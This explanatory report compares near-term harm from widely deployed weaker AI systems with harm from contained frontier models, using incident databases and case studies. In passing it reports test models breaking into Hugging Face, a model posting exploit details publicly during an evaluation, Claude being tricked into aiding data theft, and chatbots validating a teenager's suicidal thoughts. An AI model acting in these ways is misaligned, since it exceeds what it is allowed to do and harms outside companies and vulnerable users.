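# Widely deployed weaker AI models and contained frontier models as sources of near-term harm

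## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have contributed to wrongful arrests, fraud, fatal car crashes and mistaken deportations. Most of the recorded harm comes from widely available systems, many of them old or simple. Yet much safety work focuses on the strongest models, some of which only their makers can run. Discussions of this mismatch usually compare the near-term danger of "weak and widely deployed" AI with that of "frontier and contained" AI.

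The comparison combines two distinctions, how capable a system is and who can use it. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability in existence on the date in question, and a weaker model is clearly behind that level. A system is widely deployed if the public or ordinary customers can use it through an app, a paid interface, a product or downloadable weights (the trained parameters that make a model work). It is contained if only the developer's staff, testers or a small vetted group can use it. "Contained" describes only who has access, and containment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

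| | Widely deployed | Contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Flagship models on sale to the public | Models for vetted customers, or still under test at the developer |
| **Weaker** | Cheaper and older chatbots, most open-weight models, single-purpose scoring and recognition tools | Experimental or superseded models that never left the laboratory |

The usual contrast covers only one diagonal of this table. It leaves out frontier models that anyone with a subscription can use, which are now the leading companies' main products, and weaker models that exist only inside a laboratory. Fewer examples of these weaker models become public, but *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) mentions one. A team of 1,000 software agents running on Claude Fable 5.2, which is sold to the public, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can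 check. This took 30 hours, while an earlier, unreleased research version of Claude had needed 11 days. One task is weak evidence of a model's general ability, but it shows that an unreleased model is not necessarily stronger than a public one.

Comparing widely deployed weaker models with contained frontier models leaves out contained weaker models and widely deployed frontier models, so capability and access both vary at once. If the deployed models turn out to have done more harm, that result alone cannot separate the effect of low capability from the effect of wide access. Comparing weaker and frontier models that are both on public sale comes closer to isolating the effect of capability.

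Models from Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, show most clearly that the two variables can vary independently. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The same underlying model therefore belongs in both of the frontier cells.

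According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when safeguards flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The public therefore has a frontier model for financial analysis but a weaker one for many questions about hacking, so the table strictly applies to one ability at a time.

Access to a model can also change quickly while its capability stays the same. The forerunner of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, had "strictly limited distribution" from early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a general release, but it began selling a public version, Fable 5, on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Government directives then took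 Fable and Mythos models off the market temporarily, before Anthropic restored access (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in stages in September, starting with customers in a program called Daybreak and then expanding to ordinary subscribers (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

### Why "frontier" needs a date

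Claude Fable 5.1 went from leading to trailing in about two months. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the newly released GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. That was five points below Fable 5.1, according to the firm's notes, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, up from 17.9%.

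By then Fable 5.1 had also fallen behind Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, and in the company's November table of scores it beats the 5.1 generation on 14 of 15 measures and loses the other by 0.3 of a percentage point. Similarly, OpenAI's model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol, was released on November 17 and outscored GPT-6 Astra, the company's September flagship, on an evaluation named LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

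Whether a model counts as frontier or weaker depends on the date of the incident, so an accident involving Fable 5.1 in September belongs in the frontier row, and the same accident in December belongs in the weaker row. Without the date, an analyst looking back will file almost every past incident under "weaker", because old models are weak by current standards. For example, criminals were using ChatGPT to write malicious software in December 2022, weeks after its launch. It was then among the best models available to the public, though it is feeble by the standards of December 2026.

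Even on a given date, the boundary between frontier and weaker models is somewhat blurred, because no model leads on every test. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, so the definition has to include models "near" the top.

The label "frontier" also describes only a model's rank, while the damage a malicious user can do depends on the model's capabilities. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a restricted model of the previous generation. Anthropic keeps Opus 5.5's safeguards on for ordinary customers. Still, some of the "weaker" models of late 2026 would have led the field that summer.

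### The models of December 2026

Mythos 5.2 is restricted to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. The public flagships include Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its frontier model for the hardest projects. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol are a step below them, the cheaper versions that the same companies recommend for daily use. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra but can be nearly as capable. Newsroom America reports that it came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Whether Sol counts as "clearly behind" the frontier depends on the task.

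Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, trail the closed frontier by some months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places in the Artificial Analysis ranking on September 1, and open-weight models the next four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier as of December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Once others have copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5.

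Many consequential systems don't appear in such rankings. In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as estimating criminal risk or the risk of child maltreatment. Most of these programs use decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. They belong in the weaker, widely deployed category with last year's chatbots, though the people they affect seldom choose to use them.

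### Incidents and hazards

Counting harm requires a rule about what counts, and the two best-known rules differ. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line at actual harm. Under the definition that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote for it, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of four kinds:

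- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

An incident is serious if it involves a death or comparably grave harm under one of these headings. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

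The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive built mainly from news reports, counts near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. For near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The guide uses "issue" for harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

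Suppose a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. The database would record this as an incident, while the OECD's definition would make it a hazard. Both classifications are valid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. For a tally of harm done, the OECD's narrower definition is more useful. It limits incidents to events in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, so near misses should be counted separately.

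By default the database excludes demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out for real and model errors that stay inside testing. These exclusions affect contained models more than deployed ones, because most of what goes wrong with a contained model is of that sort. Contained models will therefore tend to produce many hazards and few incidents, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence that they behave well.

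### Three ways harm arises

An AI system can cause harm when it malfunctions, when someone deliberately misuses it, or when it works as designed in a use that hurts people. These three categories condense the six mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases from the AI Incident Database.

Malfunction covers errors, breakdowns and biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm set disabled people's hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to look. Human supervisors often fail to catch such errors. A testing company's voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain as suspicious. Reviewers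 still confirmed more than half of those tests as invalid, and the government canceled visas based on their list.

In misuse, the user intends harm and the developer does not. Users of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to imitate celebrities saying hateful things, and state-backed hackers used ChatGPT to write deceptive messages to defense and cryptocurrency firms. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is usually a step toward misuse.

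A system can also do damage while working exactly as intended. Sometimes the damage is the purpose, as with "nudify" apps that make fake sexual images of real people. In other cases nobody wants it. Starbucks used a scheduling program that had no bug and no malicious user, but it fitted shifts to predicted customer traffic and so left staff with constantly changing hours and unstable incomes.

Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 to AI failure, the largest group. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders rarely learn which model was involved. This also makes such cases hard to place in either row of the table.

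More capable models would affect these mechanisms differently. They give a malicious user more uplift, which is the extra harm a person can do with AI compared with without it. They could increase or reduce harm from malfunction, since a better model makes fewer errors on a given task but people then trust it with larger tasks. A more accurate forecast would not reduce the harm to workers from a scheduling program that doesn't account for their needs.

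### From past harm to the next serious incident

The remaining questions are which kinds of system have caused the harm so far and what we can infer from that record about where the next serious incident will come from.

Hoffmann concludes from past incidents that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She bases this on the many single-purpose systems among her cases and does not calculate a correlation, and she warns that an archive built on journalism favors events that attract attention. The finding plausibly describes the record, but it cannot by itself settle the question about the future. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count combines how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm, so a model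 with few users will have few recorded incidents even if it is dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment and much less from development, which would make the record of deployed systems a fair guide to what comes next. But the OECD's definition explicitly covers harm from developing a system before its broad release, and the Hugging Face breach was real damage from models that the public could not use. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the systems on public sale keep changing. Mythos-class ability was available to a handful of organizations in April 2026 and, with safeguards, to the general public in June, so incident records from the spring contain almost nothing about how it behaves when the public uses it.

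## How to sort recorded incidents by capability and access

Incident databases label their entries in many ways, but seldom in the two ways that this comparison needs. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, uses language models to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the labels cover the type of risk, the severity of the harm, whether anyone intended it, the stage in the system's life at which it arose, and the system's risk level under the European Union's AI Act. They don't cover how the system ranked against the frontier at the time or who could use it. An analyst has to work out both from the underlying reports, which takes six steps:

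1. Identify the system and its version. ChatGPT is a product that has run on many different models, so its name alone does not settle how capable the system was. If the reports mention only a type of tool, such as a voice cloner, record the type.
2. Compare the system with the frontier on the date of the harm. The date of the first news story can be months or years too late.
3. Record who could use the system on that date. Facial recognition software on sale to police forces counts as widely deployed although private citizens can't buy it, because police forces are its ordinary customers.
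4. Ask whether an older or simpler system would have served as well.
5. Rate the severity, separately for each kind of harm.
6. Mark what is unknown, and resist filling the gap with the likeliest guess.

Many records lack the date that the second step needs. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined 1,901 incidents and found a start date for the harm in 1,036 of them. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database. For a chatbot, an error of a few months can put the incident in the wrong row.

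The fourth step is to separate the capability a system had from the capability the harm required. A fraudster may use a frontier chatbot to write an email that a two-year-old model would have written just as well. The incident still belongs in the frontier row, but it is poor evidence that frontier capability is dangerous, and keeping the newest models from the public would not have prevented it. Hoffmann recommends that developers make a similar comparison by measuring a model's uplift.

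To apply the test, the analyst first lists what the AI did in the incident, then looks for an earlier case in which an available system did the same things. Finally, the analyst asks whether using the older system would have changed the cost, the scale or the chance of success. Scale is easy to overlook, because an old model may manage each step of an attack and still be too unreliable to repeat it thousands of times without supervision. The answer can be yes, no, partly or unknown, and it is always a judgment about something that did not happen.

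### The deepfake fraud against Arup

In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. Arup is a London-based design and engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees (Fortune, 2024). Police did not name the victim, but in May the firm confirmed the fraud and the use of "fake voices and images" (ITV News, *British engineering giant Arup victim of £20m deepfake scam*, 2024).

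The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes how the fraud worked. Someone posing as the finance chief at the British head office emailed the employee an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police believe that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the real executive, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. After giving their instructions, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. A police superintendent said that every participant except the victim was an imitation (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to The Standard, the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week, and the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem credible.

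**System and version.** Both are unknown. The police accounts do not name the software, and the fraudsters may have used different programs for the faces and the voices.

**Position against the frontier.** This tool counts as weaker because imitating faces and voices is a far narrower ability than those of the leading general models of January 2024. It could have been the best of its kind, but altering existing footage ahead of time is much easier than generating a convincing conversation live.

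**Access.** The fraudsters presumably used a widely deployed model. No report suggests that they had a laboratory's restricted model, and commercial voice cloning had been available for at least a year; the 4chan users who imitated celebrities had used it in early 2023.

**An older or simpler system** would probably have been enough. The same government reply describes a Hong Kong syndicate that used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. Imitating several colleagues in a meeting is harder than passing an identity check, but this meeting involved no interaction, which made the task easier. Police later advised the public to ask suspicious callers to turn their heads or to test them with questions, and a recording would fail both checks.

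**Severity.** The financial loss was very large, and no physical harm was reported. Arup said the incident did not affect its financial stability or business operations, so raters could reasonably give different scores depending on whether they look at the sum lost or the effect on the victim.

**Unknowns.** The software, the culprits, and how much the video added to the emails and messages. Police were still investigating in June 2024.

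The Arup fraud therefore belongs among weaker, widely deployed systems. We can be fairly confident about both capability and access, but not about which product was used. The size of a loss is a bad guide to capability, as similar frauds show. The loan syndicate's fraud involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost. In May 2024, another fake finance chief used altered video in a meeting with a trading company employee and obtained nearly HK$4 million. All three frauds used similar kinds of technology, and the sums depended heavily on how much money the victim could move.

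### One incident in each of the other cells

The Hugging Face and Meta cases below are entries in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists them among those added from May to July 2026.

| Incident | Cell | Would an older or simpler system have served? | Harm | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Claude, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025 | Frontier, widely deployed | Probably not at the same speed and scale | Break-ins at a small number of organizations | How far the attackers would have got without it |
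| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test, July 2026 | Frontier, contained | Unclear | Compromise of an outside company's working systems | Whether models then on public sale could have done it |
| Advice from an internal AI agent at Meta, March 2026 | Weaker (provisional), contained | Probably, since bad advice takes little capability | Alleged exposure of sensitive data to unauthorized employees | Which model the agent used |

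The Meta case is the hardest of the three to place with confidence because the entry's title shows that the agent was internal but does not name the underlying model. If Meta's staff were using one of the leading models of March 2026, the incident belongs one row higher.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton reported that editors added 108 entries in the three months to January. They added 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that.

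Many of those additions concern older events that the editors had gone looking for, so they don't measure how fast harm is growing. Atherton worked backward through the local press while researching fakes around Kosovo's election, and 15 of the 148 newest entries concern Kosovo. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a place.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because software collects its cases from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and the OECD website later showed a total of about 17,048, with entries running into September. That total includes events that harmed nobody, such as a September entry about a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only cases of actual harm since 2016 and merged duplicates,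 which left 6,129 incidents from the monitor. Adding a combined 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, brought the total to 9,001 incidents up to September 6, 2026. This is the best available total of reported harm, but it covers only incidents that became public.

The current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes about half of the AI Incident Database's entries as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. Malicious use is the largest category, and the vast majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In an older version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 were fraud or manipulation, or roughly 27% of the whole database at that time.

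Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's breakdown by year, and the most common purpose is making deepfake video. Fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Because the total number of incidents is growing, the number of these failures could rise even as their share falls, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that better models fail less often.

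*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) also attributes most incidents to the way people used the systems. Two of the researchers reviewed 499 incidents involving generative AI and coded each for the type of output, the people harmed, the kind of harm, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed someone other than the user, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, cited in the paper, found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Counting a product's users can miss most of the people it endangers, because the victim of a deepfake, for example, may never have used the software.

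*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) uses a 2026 collection of security records to check an expert ranking of the security risks in software built on large language models. Of 6,639 labeled cases, 2,394 (36%) involved no vulnerability in a language model. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. The collection therefore appears to offer direct evidence about simpler systems.

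That description is doubtful because of where the labeled cases came from. Only 342 came from AIAAIC, which records harms. The other 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must have come from those databases. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that their keyword search matched anything that mentioned "AI" or "machine learning". A vulnerability record describes a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The 36% is therefore evidence that AI security problems extend well beyond language models, but much weaker evidence about which systems hurt people.

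### Capability as a predictor of harm

Hoffmann wrote *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She concludes that capability is a poor predictor of harm, and argues that policies that single out models by their general capability or computing power would miss the harm that simpler systems do. In her view, the context and governance of a system's design, testing and use matter more than its capability.

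Systems with far less general ability than frontier models have caused serious harm. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. At least eleven entries in the AI Incident Database concern wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. In Chicago, the gunfire detection system ShotSpotter sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911.

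These cases prove that serious harm does not require high capability. They do not show whether more capability raises the risk, which Hoffmann did not set out to test. She drew her random sample to check that her six mechanisms of harm also fit newer cases. Her conclusion is a good argument against exempting simple systems from oversight, but it gives little reason to worry less about powerful ones.

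### How sorting goes wrong

Incident reports seldom name the model involved. The AI Incident Database has a page for *Unknown generative AI tools*, whose entries include a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting an investment scam and a lawsuit against 16 websites that made pornographic deepfakes. In both entries, the developer field contains only a description such as "deepfake technology developers". Even the use of AI is often uncertain, so many of the database's titles include the phrase "purportedly AI-generated".

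Press reports that name a product often omit the model version. Among the 148 entries from May to July 2026, twelve titles mention ChatGPT or GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, and only two of those titles identify the model. Atherton's previous roundup describes how someone tricked Claude into helping to steal Mexican government data, but doesn't say which Claude model was used. The product name is enough to classify that incident by access, because Claude is sold to the public, but not by capability.

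Companies' own disclosures add little of the missing information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings with US securities regulators. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the event nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

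Access can be ambiguous too. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the incidents independently, and the labels agreed less on who had deployed a system than on the type of risk. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as deployers. An analyst who took that field literally could mistake a break-in for ordinary customer access.

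Categories also overlap. A deepfake that spreads political lies fits three of the categories that Lambros and Wilson used: misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI, and attacks that use images or sound to get around safeguards. Their classifier could assign it to only one. When they checked the classifications by hand, the share of cases that belonged in their assigned category ranged from 13% to 93%, depending on the category.

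Severity is even harder to rate. In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate the same ten incidents on ten kinds of harm, using only the reports in the database. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, which is conventionally considered "fair". The measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement on the risk level under the AI Act was higher, at 0.56.

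According to the pilot, the reviewers disagreed because the reports were incomplete, their experience differed and the categories called for judgment. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely, and kappa scores can be low when most ratings are identical, as they may be if a typical incident involves only one or two of the ten harms. Even so, two informed people often disagreed about how severe the harm was after reading the same reports.

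This affects the tracker's own severity ratings, because MIT judges its language models against human reviewers. Several models matched the reviewers' agreed severity ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had first matched each other, but that is a low bar. Four of the eight models at first did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level only after the researchers rewrote its instructions, and they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study with cases held back for checking.

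Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case in their ratings when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This rule is consistent and easy to apply, but the resulting ratings mix possible harm with actual harm.

### Access is clearer than capability

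The counts clearly show that nearly all publicly recorded incidents involve systems that were already in use. MIT's figure of 2% for incidents before deployment is an imperfect measure of incidents involving contained models, because a model offered only to vetted customers is already deployed, and a flaw from the training stage can cause harm after release. But the gap is too wide for moderate errors to close. Even if the classifier had missed four out of every five incidents before deployment, their true share would be only about 10%.

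Judging by their titles, three of the 148 newest entries, again about 2%, clearly involve a model or agent that was internal or under test at its developer. Two are the Hugging Face breach and the Meta case. In the third, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a security exploit on public websites during an evaluation at Anthropic. This share does not measure how dangerous contained models are per use.

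The record is much less informative about capability. Around half of incidents involve generated images, voices or video. Many of these involve cheap single-purpose apps and belong in the weaker row, but others involve the main products of leading companies. Atherton lists cases in which users had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sexualize photographs of a woman killed in Minneapolis, and in which Gemini reportedly produced false images of captured American soldiers. "Nudify" apps could have made similar sexualized images, so the answer to the older-system test may be yes even when the system used belongs near the frontier.

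A tally by capability should therefore count the cases twice, once with every unidentified system in the weaker row and once with every one in the frontier row, and report both results as a range. The range would be wide. Even if the 48 cases that Hoffmann could not classify as misuse or harmful design were the only ones of unknown capability, the weaker systems' share of her 200 cases would be uncertain by 24 percentage points.

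## Harm from systems used by the public

The most serious cases are better documented than the average database entry because courts, regulators and parliaments have examined many of them and identified the system involved. The extra detail makes it easier to assess whether a more capable system would have done more or less harm.

### Automated decisions: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The officials who checked the claims could not see why a claim's score was high.

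A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could lead the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefits, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost homes and jobs, and more than a thousand children from affected families went into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

That total overstates the model's role. The model only selected claims for checking, and many families were instead suspected because officials investigated a childminding agency and treated all its clients as possible fraudsters.

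A more accurate model would probably have flagged fewer honest parents, but it would not have changed the penalty, which caused most of the harm. It might also have used other data as a proxy for nationality. The scandal did not require advanced AI, since a list of hand-written rules could have picked out much the same families.

### Driver assistance: Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In an investigation closed in April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes, in which 29 people died. It set aside crashes that accounted for 15 of these deaths. Seven people died in crashes that were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged, four in crashes where another vehicle was at fault, and four in crashes where the evidence was inconclusive.

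NHTSA linked Tesla's Autopilot to 14 deaths, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. The true number could be higher because Tesla receives data from only some types of crash, which NHTSA estimates make up about 18% of those reported to police. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* also mentions many crashes with serious injuries.

In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. According to NHTSA, these crashes happened when the driver had stopped paying attention and the car met something that Autopilot could not detect or respond to. A more capable system would therefore have prevented some of these deaths, which makes Autopilot the clearest case of harm from a system too weak for the way people used it.

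Better supervision of drivers could also have prevented some of these crashes. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances inadequate for a system that needs constant human supervision. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those controls, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. A modest improvement in detection could even lead to more crashes if drivers responded by watching the road less.

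### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Victims reported losing nearly $21 billion to all online crime that year, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of the losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses from them.

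The $893 million covers every reported use of AI, including fake profiles and scripted chats, and the FBI does not say how much of it involved cloned voices or faces. Investment scams made up $632 million of the total. Criminals running these scams use AI to fake videos of celebrities and executives and to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates the voice of a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

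The count also depends on what victims notice. The FBI points out that losses to investment scams of all kinds exceeded $8 billion, and infers that many victims did not realize AI was involved. That may be true, but many of those scams may not have used AI. The count could also include scams that used no AI, since a victim of a fake "AI trading" platform might mention AI even if the criminals used none.

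The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's total. The higher AI figure therefore seems to come from a general adjustment for unreported crime, not from separate evidence about AI.

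The software behind these frauds is usually unknown. Booth (2026) reported in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unidentified AI developer. Atherton argues that the fakes only have to be plausible long enough to make someone act. He calls the result "industrialized plausibility": criminals produce the fakes cheaply, adjust them based on which ones attract clicks, and spread them through social networks' advertising systems. In one case, criminals used fake investment advertisements to take 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes, an average of 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,000) each.

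More capable video generators would probably have made little difference to frauds like this or the Arup fraud. But better language models have probably increased the number of people one gang can reach, because earlier chat software could not have kept up thousands of varied and convincing conversations.

### Sexual images of real people: Grok

In late December 2025, xAI updated Grok, which is built into the social network X, and users began using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cites one estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. The number of people in the images is unknown.

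Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

People could make such images without a leading company's model. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial "nudify" app on ordinary photographs of their classmates. In Zacatecas, Mexico, someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors. Grok made the abuse more convenient and more public because users could request an image in a reply on X, and the result would appear there, where the victim's followers could see it.

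A better image generator would have made the pictures more realistic and the harm probably worse. Refusing the requests could have prevented the pictures, and xAI's later restrictions suggest that the company could have set some limits from the start. Still, Booth notes that deepfake incidents rose while quality and access were both improving rapidly, and the incident counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

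### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use his death to show a weakness in safety testing. Developers usually test a model's answers one at a time, but a relationship can become dangerous over months without any single message breaking a rule. Character.AI did not direct Setzer to crisis help when he mentioned self-harm, and it offered emotionally intimate role-play to a minor. A Texas family also sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot had suggested to their teenage son that killing his parents would be understandable.

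Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Carrier Management (2025), they allege that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. The model was GPT-4o.

Much of the parents' case concerns OpenAI's product decisions. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege the company automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. OpenAI said it was saddened by the death and published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

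Other families have brought similar cases. Two lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. The chatbot allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were trying to kill him, the Daily Journal reports. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are all allegations by one side. Suicide usually has several causes, and no one can tell from a transcript what would have happened without the chatbot.

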